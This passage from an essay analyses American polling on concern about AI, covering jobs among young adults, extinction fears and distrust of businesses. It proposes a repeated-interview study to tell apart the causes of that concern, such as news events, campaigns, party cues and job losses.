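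A defender of the account could reasonably reply that people who expected AI to improve rapidly in 2023 had no reason to become more frightened each time it did. Their concern should increase only when AI turns out worse than expected. On that view, the fall in concern in 2024 might have been reasonable, since ChatGPT had been around for two years and nothing terrible had happened. But this version of the account can explain any change in concern unless someone recorded what people expected beforehand.

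The account explains concern about jobs much better, because it predicts who should worry. If AI threatens entry-level work first, people starting their careers should become more concerned than others, and they have.

| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 52% | 47% |
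| Ages 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 56% | 59% |

Pew's total has stayed flat since 2023, but concern rose by 13 points among the youngest adults and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Gallup also found concern rising among the young. In a single year, the share of young people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent, and the share who expected it to create jobs fell from 14 to 5 percent. Andrew Mamo, the Democratic campaign adviser, told Mills's panel that younger union members in Michigan were under great stress about what AI meant for the careers they were beginning.

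The polls show young people losing faith in their job prospects and in businesses. The share of adults under 30 with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29 to 41 percent in a year. Neither an elite nor a campaign easily explains this. Creators paid by safety groups are a plausible alternative explanation because they have young audiences, but many of their videos are about AI escaping control. The grassroots model fits about as well as the objectivist account, since it also allows people to draw conclusions from their own lives.

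Knowing whether the harm is real would help separate those two, but the polls are less useful on that question. In April 2026, 74 percent of Americans told YouGov that nobody they knew had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI, and only 2 percent said they had themselves. This suggests the fear has little basis, though the question could miss the harm done when a company stops hiring graduates, since respondents could not name a victim. Polls also differ on whether workers have become more afraid for their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who feared for their jobs rose from 21 to 30 percent between April 2025 and March 2026, while YouGov found 35 percent in both July 2023 and June 2025 and 36 percent in April 2026. YouGov (2026) also found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026 in the share expecting fewer jobs in the country, which stood at 63 percent.

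The objectivist account predicts that people who know AI best will be the most alarmed about extinction. Some polling supports this. Among Americans who never used AI tools, 37 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 63 percent of those who used them often. In December 2024 the figure was 49 percent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, against 36 percent overall. But using a chatbot doesn't give people evidence about superintelligence, and people who read a lot about AI also read a lot of warnings. Frequent users also tend to be optimistic about AI's wider effects. In June 2025, 51 percent of those who used it at least weekly expected it to be good for society, and 27 percent expected it to be bad.

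Some of the distrust may reflect people's experience with social media more than AI itself. In early 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 29 percent of Americans thought AI had been good for society, close to the 26 percent who thought so of social media and far below the 77 percent for computers. People who feel that social media made their lives worse may expect the same from AI.

### A study that could separate the causes

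These polls can rule out causes of public concern, but they are poor evidence that any particular cause was responsible. Almost all of them are American. YouGov also recruits its respondents from volunteers, which can badly distort results. Roser cites a poll of volunteers in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3 percent with a random sample. A constant bias distorts a trend less than a single figure, but nobody can be sure the bias is constant.

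Small samples are another problem. YouGov's surveys of June 2025 and April 2026 have margins of error of about 4 and 3.8 points. The margin for the difference between them is √(4² + 3.8²), or about 5.5 points, so the rise in extinction fears from 43 to 45 percent could easily be due to chance.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help a great deal, and one pollster already does it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed 1,330 Americans about AI between February 17 and March 20 and reached 1,241 of them again between June 16 and July 19. The second round ended two days before OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so it happens to record what these people thought just before the news broke.

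Interviewing the same people twice makes changes in opinion easier to detect because most of the variation between people cancels out. If two separate samples each have a margin of error of 3.5 points, the margin for the change between them is about 4.9 points. If both rounds interview the same people, that margin is multiplied by √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. For a plausible r of 0.7, it falls to about 2.7 points.

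To learn why people changed their minds, a researcher would also need monthly interviews with separate questions on extinction, jobs, data centers and misuse. Each interview should begin by asking, without offering a list of answers, what the country's most important problem is. Respondents would agree to share a record of the news and videos they saw, and say what work they do. Safety groups and the industry could contribute by running their advertisements in randomly chosen regions.

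Each cause would produce a different pattern in the polls. If the Hugging Face intrusion frightened people, those who heard about it should have become more afraid of losing control of AI, whatever their party, and before seeing any campaign's account of it. If campaigns raised concern, it should increase in the regions that got the advertisements and not in the others. If people follow their party's leaders, the opinions of Democrats and Republicans should diverge in the days after those leaders speak, even without new evidence. And if jobs are the reason, people in occupations where hiring has dropped should worry first and mention jobs when they explain why.

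Running the same study in Britain would help to show how much depends on American party politics. The most valuable baseline would have been detailed interviews with a few thousand people in the autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but it is too late to collect that now.
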